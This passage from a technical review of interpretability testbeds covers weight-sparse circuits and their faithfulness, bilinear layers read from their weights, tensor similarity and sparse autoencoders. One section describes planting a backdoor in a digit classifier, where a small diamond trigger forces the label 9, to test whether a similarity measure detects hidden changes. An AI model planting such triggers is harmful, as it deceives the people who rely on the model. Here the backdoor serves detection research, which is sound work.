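Gao and colleagues also argue that averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than help it. That may be true of a circuit picked at random, but a search over thousands of switches, repeated 256 times, can find the rare combinations that help.

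### Pruned circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026) tested how far this happens in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori trained one dense and three sparse transformers on simple children's stories. Each had two layers, and between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of the sparse models' weights were nonzero. Drori closely followed Gao and colleagues' pruning method, but set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values because this usually gave smaller circuits.

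The first task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The second was a simplified version of the IOI task, in which the model completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her" to match the first name. The third was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The main result mostly held up. All the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori then found four signs that they did not describe the models' computation.

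**A circuit for a meaningless task.** Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No model trained on stories would learn this. Yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95%, so finding a circuit that performs this well is not enough to show that the model performs the task. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so real behaviour was easier to isolate. The model does represent the gender of names, and the circuit probably connected this representation to the arbitrary outputs.

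In the original model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit contains this head but none of its queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its only remaining value nodes are active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. In a prompt of eight tokens, for example, the head would pass on an eighth of the name's value, with the correct sign. According to Drori, the original head could not have worked this way. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend specifically to the name.

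Some nodes behave differently in the pruned model than in the original. One node in an IOI circuit is negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another node detects the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but in the original its value at the last token does not depend on the first name. A third node, from the punctuation task, separates questions from statements only after pruning. Labels based on these nodes' activations in the pruned model would be wrong for the original.

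**Different behaviour on new prompts.** When Drori pruned on the IOI task, the two names in each prompt always had opposite genders. Two rules work equally well on such prompts:

| Names | Right answer | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita, Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo, Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita, Mia | her | her | him |

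One of the sparse models gave the right answer 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they matched, so it must mostly rely on the first name. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders matched, which means they relied on the second name. These circuits were small and accurate on the pruning data, but on the bottom two rows of the table they predicted the opposite of what the model predicts.

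The last result matters most for anyone who wants a reference answer. The rival circuits in the XOR network gave the same output on every input, but these circuits produce outputs that differ from the model's, and which kind a researcher gets depends partly on the random seed.

### Why normalisation helps small circuits

Drori attributes part of this to normalisation. Before the final output, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the stream has size 10, and 40 nodes each contribute 0.1 towards the right answer, for a total of 4. After normalisation, the signal for the right answer is 0.4. If pruning keeps only five of these nodes, the total falls to 0.5. But if it also removes so much else that the stream's size falls to 1.25, the signal is still 0.4, so the five nodes appear to contribute as much as the original 40.

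To close this loophole, Drori ran the original model, saved the numbers it divided by, and used the same numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the signal would then be only 0.05. As expected, this produced much larger circuits at the same loss, but it didn't reliably make them more faithful. On the IOI task, circuits from the model with 3,072 channels generalised better to prompts with matching genders, while those from the model with 1,024 channels generalised worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference.

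*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studies vision transformers whose weights were cut after training. With normalisation held fixed, their circuits were slightly larger than those of the dense original at the same fidelity. This does not overturn the sixteenfold result of Gao and colleagues, whose models were trained with few weights from the start, but that result is worth repeating with fixed normalisation. Their models also normalise the residual stream, which can make a weak signal look strong, and rescaling the output scores after pruning can do the same.

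### Repairing the search

Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. That is fair, because every failure above compares a pruned model with the intact one. It is also unclear how much the problem affects the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori replaced pruned activations with zeros, used two-layer models trained on English stories, and did not test the string-closing circuit. Drori suggests that replacing activations with their averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. A researcher who replied to the post reported that averages generally gave smaller circuits than zeros in their own experiments.

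Some evidence also supports the original circuits. Gao and colleagues used their circuit for counting nested brackets to correctly predict inputs that would cause the complete model to make mistakes. A circuit like Drori's second-name rule would have failed such a test.

Another reply to Drori is that the problem comes from removing every unselected node at once. Two of these nodes can cancel each other, as in the $3x+2$ network, so removing both changes nothing even though each one matters. In a large network, a search can exploit many such pairs. Twenty unselected nodes can be removed in more than a million combinations, and ordinary pruning tries only one.

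The proposed remedy is to test the circuit with many combinations of unselected nodes present, chosen either at random or by an adversary searching for the most damaging one. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever of these nodes are present. Gupta and colleagues used a version of the random approach in their later models, swapping half of the unselected nodes together. According to the reply, this also removes the need to hold normalisation fixed. A circuit that relied on a small residual stream would presumably fail once some of the removed nodes returned.

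Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed such an adversary for a different purpose. Their method splits the weight matrices of a dense language model into about 10,000 simple pieces and predicts which ones each token needs. It then requires the model's output to survive the partial or complete removal of any combination of the others. The adversary searches for the worst combination by gradient ascent, and a longer search finds worse ones:

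| Steps in the adversary's search | Change in the model's output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| Every weight matrix set to zero, for comparison | 67.24 |

The explanation holds up moderately well against a short adversarial search but badly against a long one. It isn't clear that it should survive every attack, because an adversary with enough freedom can break even a correct explanation by combining tiny, meaningless effects. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same removals for every text in a batch. Researchers still have to judge how strong an attack a faithful circuit should survive.

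Nobody seems to have published a test of this remedy on weight-sparse circuits. Drori wants a better measure of faithfulness first, then a pruning method that satisfies it, and then a check of whether sparse models still have the smaller circuits. One simple measure has already proved unsatisfactory. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was removed, and the pruned circuits contained few of the top 20. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. They may only keep the other activations in their normal range, as a constant would, and it is debatable whether a circuit should include them.

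### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove a single nonzero weight instead of pruning the model, and examine when that weight matters across all kinds of text, without choosing a task. Because they leave every other weight in place, the search cannot combine removals that cancel each other out.

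Their method sets a weight to zero and records how much the model's prediction changes at each token. It then shows a language model the token positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side. The language model writes 100 short Python functions, each a guess at a rule for when the weight matters. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the best rule was that the current token is `import` or `from`.

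To score a rule $f$, the method compares four versions of the model. $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, and $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_f$ is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss when it is present only where the rule is false. Two quantities follow:

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

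Recovery should be close to 1 and inverse close to 0, because the weight should have an effect only where the rule is true. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse, and a weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.3400, which rises to 2.3410 without the weight. Restoring the weight only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule is false lowers the loss to 2.3408, so inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and one minus inverse (0.8), which is 0.8, and the weight passes.

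A rule that is true everywhere would score a perfect 1 while explaining nothing, so the method rejects any rule that is true at more than half of the tokens. A rule that is true at a random half of the tokens would score about 0.5, well below the threshold.

With 100 guesses per weight, some rules will fit by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored the winning rule again on ten separate samples of text that the language model had not seen. A weight is robustly interpretable if its average score on these samples passes the threshold and is reliably higher than chance would produce. They applied the test to MLP weights from four models:

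| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new sample | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only, so the sparse models' many zeros do not raise their scores. The sparse model from Drori looks less than twice as interpretable as its dense counterpart on the original text, but more than six times as interpretable after the repeated tests. Much of the dense models' apparent interpretability came from the particular text used for scoring. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but not the ranking of the four models.

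The difference between sparse and dense models is convincing, and it supports Drori's view that sparse training may be sound even if the pruning is not. The absolute numbers are less encouraging for reading a sparse model directly. Even in the best model, only 15% of the nonzero weights have a robust description. Among the weights with the largest effects on the loss, about a quarter have one.

Some of the failures are due to limits on the rules, which are short Python functions of nearby tokens and can't express, for example, that a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. Whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on what came before it. Rules limited to the current token scored −0.98 on this weight, but rules that could also use the previous eight tokens reached 0.83.

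The test also identifies when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases, and even a robust description of every weight would not amount to a circuit. Removing one weight at a time can also miss parts that can substitute for each other, for the same reason that ACDC dropped one input of the OR function.

Even so, descriptions at this level can correct a neuron's label. One neuron in Drori's sparse model appears from its activations to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". Six of its 20 most influential input weights respond to such verbs, but three others lower its activation on "thought", "believed" and similar words, and seven respond to punctuation. The label "speech-verb detector" describes the neuron's activations but omits much of how the network computes them.

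### Exact wiring and inferred circuits

Some facts about a weight-sparse model are known exactly, because its weights list every connection. For example, a neuron that writes to one channel cannot directly affect a neuron that reads only from others. In a dense model with superposition, two unrelated features can have a nonzero connection, called an interference weight, because they share neurons. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about the approach, describes the absence of interference weights as the main advantage of weight sparsity, if one treats the neurons and channels as the features.

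That condition does not always hold. Gao and colleagues report that, on harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other things. Parts can also interact outside the wiring. Normalisation divides every channel by the size of the whole stream, so each channel slightly affects all the others, and Drori's loophole relies on this. The model also keeps only the largest quarter of activations, so whether a node's activation is kept depends on its neighbours.

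Researchers infer everything else in a reported circuit: which parts perform the task, what each part stands for, and that the remaining parts don't matter. The amount of inference varies a lot between circuits. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A patient reader could follow all 41 and check whether the other 32 matter. The bracket-counting circuit uses six channels with 283 connections, and parts omitted from its description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without first choosing a task and pruning.

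These models could therefore support two kinds of test. The stricter kind would use only the wiring. If a tool reports that one neuron directly drives another, and no channel connects them, the tool is wrong whatever the task. The other would score a tool against a pruned circuit. The string-closing circuit is the best candidate, but someone should first run Drori's tests and the adversarial test on it. Otherwise a tool could score low because it found the real mechanism and the pruning did not.

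As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run SAEs, attribution graphs or a circuit-discovery benchmark on the models OpenAI released. Gao and colleagues compared their learned masks with a method that selects nodes by gradients, and the masks gave much smaller circuits at every loss level. But they scored both methods by circuit size, and Drori's results show that circuit size is a poor guide to faithfulness.

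The closest work on attribution graphs uses a different kind of sparse model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to have sparse attention patterns. The researchers trained CLTs on this model and on the original, then measured how many attention components account for 90% of the effect along each edge of the graph. The sparse model needed about a third as many heads and a sixteenth as many pairs of token positions. Its graphs were simpler, but the researchers had no known circuit to check them against. For SAEs and transcoders, the closest test is the one Korznikov and colleagues ran on their activation-sparse model.

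## Bilinear models, whose computation can be read from the weights

The weights of a weight-sparse model list every connection, but they don't show what its neurons do with the values they receive. A ReLU neuron passes on some inputs and blocks others. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, points out that the only general way to find out which is to run the network. To avoid this, Sharkey proposed bilinear layers, which use only addition and multiplication, so anyone with the weights can write a formula for the layer's output on every possible input.

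Bilinear layers are similar to the gated MLPs in many current language models. A gated MLP computes two linear maps of the input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two together. A bilinear layer omits the nonlinear function.

### From two matrices to a sum of squares

The layer multiplies its input $x$ by two matrices, $W$ and $V$, and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry:

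$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are row $a$ of the two matrices, neuron $a$ has the activation $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$. An output matrix then combines the neurons, as in any MLP. For one direction in the output, such as the score for the digit 3, let $u_a$ be the weight on neuron $a$. The output in that direction is

$$\sum_a u_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^{\mathsf T}Qx,\qquad Q=\sum_a u_a\,w_a v_a^{\mathsf T}$$

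$Q$ is the interaction matrix for that direction, and its entry $Q_{ij}$ is the weight on the product $x_ix_j$. Stacking the matrices for all the outputs gives a three-way array, the bilinear tensor, which describes the whole layer.

Only the symmetric part of $Q$ affects the output. Since $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same number, weights of 3 and 1 on them have the same effect as weights of 2 and 2. Averaging $Q$ with its transpose therefore makes it symmetric without changing any output. The part this removes, $A=\frac12(Q-Q^{\mathsf T})$, always gives $x^{\mathsf T}Ax=0$. Two layers with quite different $W$ and $V$ can have the same symmetric matrices and so compute the same function.

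A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors $q_i$, each with a number $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue. Written in terms of these directions, the output has no products of different quantities left, only squares:

$$x^{\mathsf T}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

Suppose the output is just $x_1x_2$. One neuron with $w=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$ computes it, and the matrix is

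$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $+\frac12$ along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $-\frac12$ along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2-\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2$$

On the input (3, 1), the two terms are 4 and −1, which add up to 3. If either input is zero, the terms cancel and the output is zero. Two opposite eigenvalues of similar size are therefore a sign that the layer is multiplying two quantities.

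Biases fit into the same scheme if the input gets an extra entry that is always 1. Multiplying an input by this entry gives a linear term, so the layer can compute XOR as $a+b-2ab$ as well as $(a-b)^2$. The two rules agree on all four binary inputs but give 2 and 4 on the input (2, 0). Their interaction matrices differ, so a researcher who has the weights can tell which rule a layer follows without looking for an input on which the rules disagree.

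### How ordinary these models are

Replacing standard MLPs with bilinear ones reduces performance only slightly. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues found that a bilinear language model of about 30 million parameters needed about 6% more data than a standard gated one to reach the same loss, but no more computing time. They also converted TinyLlama-1.1B into a bilinear model by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further in the usual way.

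Attention normally has its own nonlinear step, the softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Replacing the softmax with a product of two attention patterns makes nearly the whole transformer a polynomial. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, tried this with models of about 500 million parameters and found that they needed about 4% more batches of data than models with ordinary attention. Given several caveats, such as the extra parameters in the new attention layers, Riggs guesses that the true figure is between 15% worse and 10% better.

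These models are much larger than any compiled or semi-synthetic testbed. They have dense weights, learn from ordinary text, and can have as much superposition as any other model.

### A known rule in a trained network

In one test, Pearce and colleagues knew what the decomposition should find. The test came from the first of two challenges that Stephen Casper set for interpretability researchers, which he recounts in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The task was to work out the rule behind the labels of a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The rule labels an image "true" if it is similar to one particular picture of a 1, or to that picture's negative, and "false" otherwise. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, found the rule by studying the original network. According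 to Pearce and colleagues, this took a combination of methods, knowledge of the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

The original network was convolutional, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its scores for "true" and "false". They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector resembled the target 1, while the other eigenvalues were close to zero. A four-pixel version shows why one squared term is enough. Let the target be (1, 1, 0, 0) and the eigenvector point along (1, 1, −1, −1):

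| Image | Pixels | Match with eigenvector | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Negative of the target | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Half of each | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Squaring removes the sign, so the target and its negative get the same high score. The layer's biases set the threshold that separates "true" from "false". Networks without biases tended to learn other quadratic patterns that did not generalise.

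Recovering the rule from the weights alone is a success, but the rule suits the method unusually well because it has almost exactly the form of a single squared term. A rule built from many overlapping patterns would be a harder test, since eigenvectors must be perpendicular to one another and the patterns need not be. Pearce and colleagues also show the match with the target as a picture, without a score.

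The labelling rule doesn't fully describe the network's mechanism either. The network also used two smaller eigenvectors that aren't part of the rule. They sharpened the boundary between "true" and "false" on the training images, apparently by overfitting, and disappeared with stronger regularisation. Scoring a tool against the rule would penalise it for finding these eigenvectors, but scoring it against the full interaction matrix would not. Conversely, the people who solved Casper's second challenge, on a small transformer, explained how the model worked without finding the labelling rule.

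### Joining SAE features through the weights

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which directions in a layer's input and output to examine. Pearce and colleagues took them from SAEs. They trained a six-layer bilinear transformer on children's stories, then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. Let input feature $i$ have activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and let $Q$ be the interaction matrix for the encoder direction of one output feature. The value of that output feature before any thresholding is approximately

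$$\sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\,(d_i^{\mathsf T}Q\,d_j)$$

The term in brackets is the interaction between features $i$ and $j$. It is the same for all inputs, like the connection strength between two transcoder features, but it comes from the model's own weights, not from a second network trained to imitate the layer. The sum is approximate because the SAE does not reconstruct the layer's input perfectly. Treating the reconstruction error as one more feature makes the sum exact.

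Pearce and colleagues describe one circuit found this way, which they say they cherry-picked. Two output features in the fourth layer activate on words such as "not" and "never". One raises the probability of words like "good" and "safe", and the other raises the probability of words like "bad" and "hurt". Their decoder vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

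The first of these, the "not-good" feature, behaves like an AND gate. Its strongest interactions pair negation features with features that favour negative words, and neither kind has much effect without the other. If the text is heading towards "bad" and a "not" appears, the layer makes "good" more likely as the next word. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, as in the $x_1x_2$ example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature makes the activations unequal, and the contributions no longer cancel.

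The two eigenvectors summarize the circuit well but leave out a lot. When the not-good feature was active, the value predicted from them had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual value, rising to 0.76 for large activations. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variance. The remaining terms are all in the weights, but there are hundreds, and it is not clear that a person could make sense of them.

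### How simple the features are

Pearce and colleagues then checked how well a few eigenvectors predict SAE features in general. They used the story model and two larger models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. When a feature was active, predictions from its largest eigenvector alone had an average correlation of about 0.65 with its activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Predictions were generally worse for inactive features, which the researchers excluded from these correlations because noise dominates them.

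These figures depend heavily on how long the SAE has trained. For one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before, and used two eigenvectors for the correlation:

| Relative training time | Average correlation | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
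| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Someone relying on the two standard measures, reconstruction error and loss recovered, might well have stopped training early, but over the same period the features became much easier to explain in terms of the layer's weights. This is probably the most useful finding about SAEs from bilinear models so far, because there is no comparable way to notice the change in an ordinary MLP.

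With every eigenvector included, the formula gives the exact value of any direction in the output, even one chosen at random. The correlation of 0.59 therefore measures how few terms a feature needs. It doesn't show that the later features are the right ones, because a real feature could need many terms. Repeating the calculation with random directions would show how much of the correlation is due to the SAE and how much to the layer itself.

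### Exact interactions between uncertain features

A bilinear layer lets us compute exactly how any chosen features interact, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses those features. Sharkey noted early on that the choice of directions will always be somewhat arbitrary, because linear maps have no preferred set. Even the small example can be described exactly as either a single product of $x_1$ and $x_2$ or the difference between two squares.

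Eigenvectors are convenient, but they can mix unrelated patterns. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive part responded to 1s slanting one way and whose negative part responded to 1s slanting the other way. They expect more mixing in language models, where few features are present at once. For example, if each digit occupied only one quarter of the image, a single eigenvector could combine four unrelated patterns, one for each quarter.

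SAE features have their own problems, and exact weights don't remove them. If an SAE feature blends two concepts, its interactions describe the blend. The weights can settle some claims about SAEs and not others:

| Claim | Do the layer's weights settle it? |
|---|---|
| Features A and B together activate feature C | Yes, their interaction has an exact size |
| Feature A has no effect on feature C in this layer | Yes, $Q\,d_A$ must be zero |
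| A gradient-based score measures how much A contributes to C | Yes, by comparison with the exact terms |
| Feature A stands for negation | No, this depends on the texts that activate it |
| The model uses A, and not some other direction | No |
| The SAE has found every feature | No |

The third row matters for circuit discovery because methods such as attribution patching estimate contributions from gradients. For the output $x_1x_2$ on the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the altered input, the slopes are 1 and 3, so attribution patching gives each input a score of 3. That is the correct effect of removing either one, though the scores add up to twice the output. For the output $x_1^2$, the slope at 3 is 6 and the score is 18, but removing the input changes the output by only 9. In a bilinear layer, researchers could calculate errors like this for every pair of SAE features, though no published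 study appears to have done so.

The last two rows raise the question of whether there is a single right set of features. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with squared features on an ordinary language model, Qwen 3.5. Because the autoencoders were bilinear, the researchers could compare them exactly from their weights. Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparsity shared 15% to 50% of their individual features, but the overall spaces their features covered matched by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. The researchers conclude that it matters less which decomposition is true than which is easiest to interpret for a given accuracy.

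That seems reasonable for describing what a layer represents, but it gives up something a testbed is supposed to provide when the goal is to explain how the model computes. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) ask for an explanation detailed enough to reconstruct what each part it covers does, and prefer the shortest one that does this. A bilinear layer makes the first requirement easy to check, but an explanation's length depends on the reader's vocabulary.

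### More than one layer

The exact account also becomes unwieldy as layers are added. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so three layers can produce terms that multiply eight inputs together. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg decomposed a two-layer network by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output of the first and decomposing that output in turn. With 300 dimensions per layer, this gives 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg don't expect the method to be useful by itself for very large models or realistic ones with attention.

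Looking at each layer separately can also be misleading. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained a three-layer bilinear network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. It reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network. Each connection between layers seemed to use 83 to 229 dimensions when they analysed the layers one at a time, but effectively used only 2 to 13 when they took the rest of the network into account. They could remove about 70% of all the dimensions without losing accuracy.

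So a reference answer taken from one layer's weights may contain many interactions that later layers don't use. A tool that omitted these interactions would describe the network correctly, but not the layer. All the SAE results above are for single layers in transformers that still use ordinary attention.

### Comparing two networks on every input

Someone who replaces part of a model with a simpler version wants to know whether the two compute the same thing. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, introduce a measure of this, called tensor similarity, that needs no data. For two networks $A$ and $B$, it is

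$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|A(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|B(x)\|^2}}$$

where each average runs over all inputs $x$ whose entries are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Since both networks are polynomials, the averages follow from the weights, with no sampling. The result is 1 only if the two networks give the same output on every input, up to a positive constant factor.

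The two XOR rules, $a+b-2ab$ and $(a-b)^2$, agree on the four ordinary inputs, so any comparison of outputs on those inputs gives a perfect score. Over normally distributed inputs, their product averages 4 and their squares average 6 and 12, so their similarity is $4/\sqrt{72}$, or 0.47. This comparison would make obvious the kind of error that went unnoticed in the earlier transcoder example.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a hidden change to a network. They continued training a house-number classifier on data in which a tenth of the images carried a small black diamond and the label 9. The network learned to answer 9 on 96% of images with the diamond and remained accurate on clean images. They then scored each method on how clearly it separated the versions from before and after the change.

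| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Comparing outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Comparing the weight matrices directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Comparing outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last method works best but requires knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity also tracked a network forgetting and relearning a digit, and it detected changes during the training of a two-layer language model that other measures did not distinguish. These experiments compare versions of a model during training. None of them uses tensor similarity to score an SAE or a transcoder, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite unfaithful explanations as a reason the measure is needed.

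The measure could score a replacement model, but only if the replacement is also a polynomial, which rules out SAEs and transcoders that use ReLU. A bilinear layer with only its largest eigenvectors kept would qualify, and so would a bilinear transcoder. For a ReLU transcoder, researchers could estimate the same quantity by sampling random inputs, but without the guarantee. The measure also ignores overall scale, so a replacement that doubled every output would score 1 even though it would disrupt the rest of the model.

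It is debatable whether all possible inputs are the right ones to test on. A transcoder learns from the activations that real text produces, which occupy a small part of the input space. It could describe the model well on those activations and still score badly on random vectors. In a toy experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues found that tensor similarity and a comparison of outputs on the networks' own inputs correlated above 0.9 for eight of nine input distributions. For the ninth, in which one input was always −10, the correlation was 0.61, because many of the weights no longer affected the answer. The definition of tensor similarity allows other weightings of the inputs, so researchers could choose one closer to real activations, but the measure would then depend on data again.

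For networks with several layers, the algorithm evens out the order of the inputs within each layer separately, because doing this for the whole network at once would take too much computation. A low similarity score therefore doesn't prove that two deep networks behave differently. For example, if one two-layer network computes $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and another computes $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$, their outputs are always equal, but the algorithm gives them a similarity of 0 because their first layers multiply different pairs. This might be desirable in a test of mechanisms, since the intermediate steps do differ.

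A perfect score wouldn't identify the right features either. The measure can detect a replacement that computes the wrong function, but it can't distinguish between two descriptions of the same function. For example, replacing $x_1x_2$ with an equivalent difference of two squares gives a similarity of 1.

### The missing test

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that models of this kind are worth using as testbeds even if they never perform as well as standard ones. As of December 2026, hardly anyone seems to have used them that way. The MNIST experiment had a known answer, but it tested eigenvector analysis, which works only on bilinear layers. The language-model experiments used SAEs to choose directions and did not score them against anything. No published study appears to have run a transcoder, an attribution graph or a circuit-discovery algorithm on a bilinear model and compared the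 result with the model's exact interactions.

Such a test would require little new work. Researchers could train a transcoder on the layer that contains the negation circuit and check whether it finds the interaction between "not" and "bad". They would first have to decide what counts as finding it. A transcoder feature responds to one direction in the input and cannot multiply two features together, so the transcoder would probably represent the interaction as a single feature for "not" and "bad" occurring together. Its outputs might be accurate on ordinary text, but it would describe a single detector when the layer actually multiplies two quantities.

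## Testing sparse autoencoders and transcoders against known features

Bilinear models still lack the kind of test that Korznikov and colleagues ran on their activation-sparse model, the Sparse Transformer. They trained SAEs and transcoders on one of its layers and compared the learned features with the vectors that the layer uses. Other researchers test SAEs on artificial activations, without any model. They choose thousands of feature directions at random, add a few together to make each activation, and check whether an SAE recovers the directions.

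### The Sparse Transformer

The model has five layers, ordinary attention and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Row $i$ of $V_{\text{in}}$ is neuron $i$'s key, the input pattern it responds to. Column $i$ of $V_{\text{out}}$ is its value, the vector it adds to the residual stream when it is active. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and a $K$ of 8.

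Allowing so few active neurons makes predictions slightly worse. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of the model, varying the MLP width from $M = 1$ to $M = 64$ times that of the residual stream and $K$ from 8 to no limit. The final loss was close to $1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$. By this formula, a model that goes from 64 active neurons to 8 has to be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. However, very wide, very sparse models have many dead neurons, which almost never fire. At 64 times the width of the residual stream, 23% of the neurons were dead. The main model's MLPs are 32 times as wide as the residual stream, and 3.5% of their neurons are dead. It predicts about as well as a dense model with an eighth as many neurons.

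Its neurons are much easier to label than a dense model's. They scored 0.866 on the labelling test described earlier, compared with 0.605 for the dense model with the same loss. A dense model of the same width scored 0.667, so most of the gain comes from sparsity. The researchers also looked at 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable pattern in each. One fires on loud noises, and another on the lesson a character learns at the end of a story.

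*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* gives another reason to be wary of labelling scores. SAEs from language models with random weights often score about as well as SAEs from trained models. The gap between 0.866 and 0.605 is large, but a neuron that fires rarely may be easier to label, regardless of what it does. Scoring the neurons of an untrained Sparse Transformer would show how much of the gap comes from sparsity alone.

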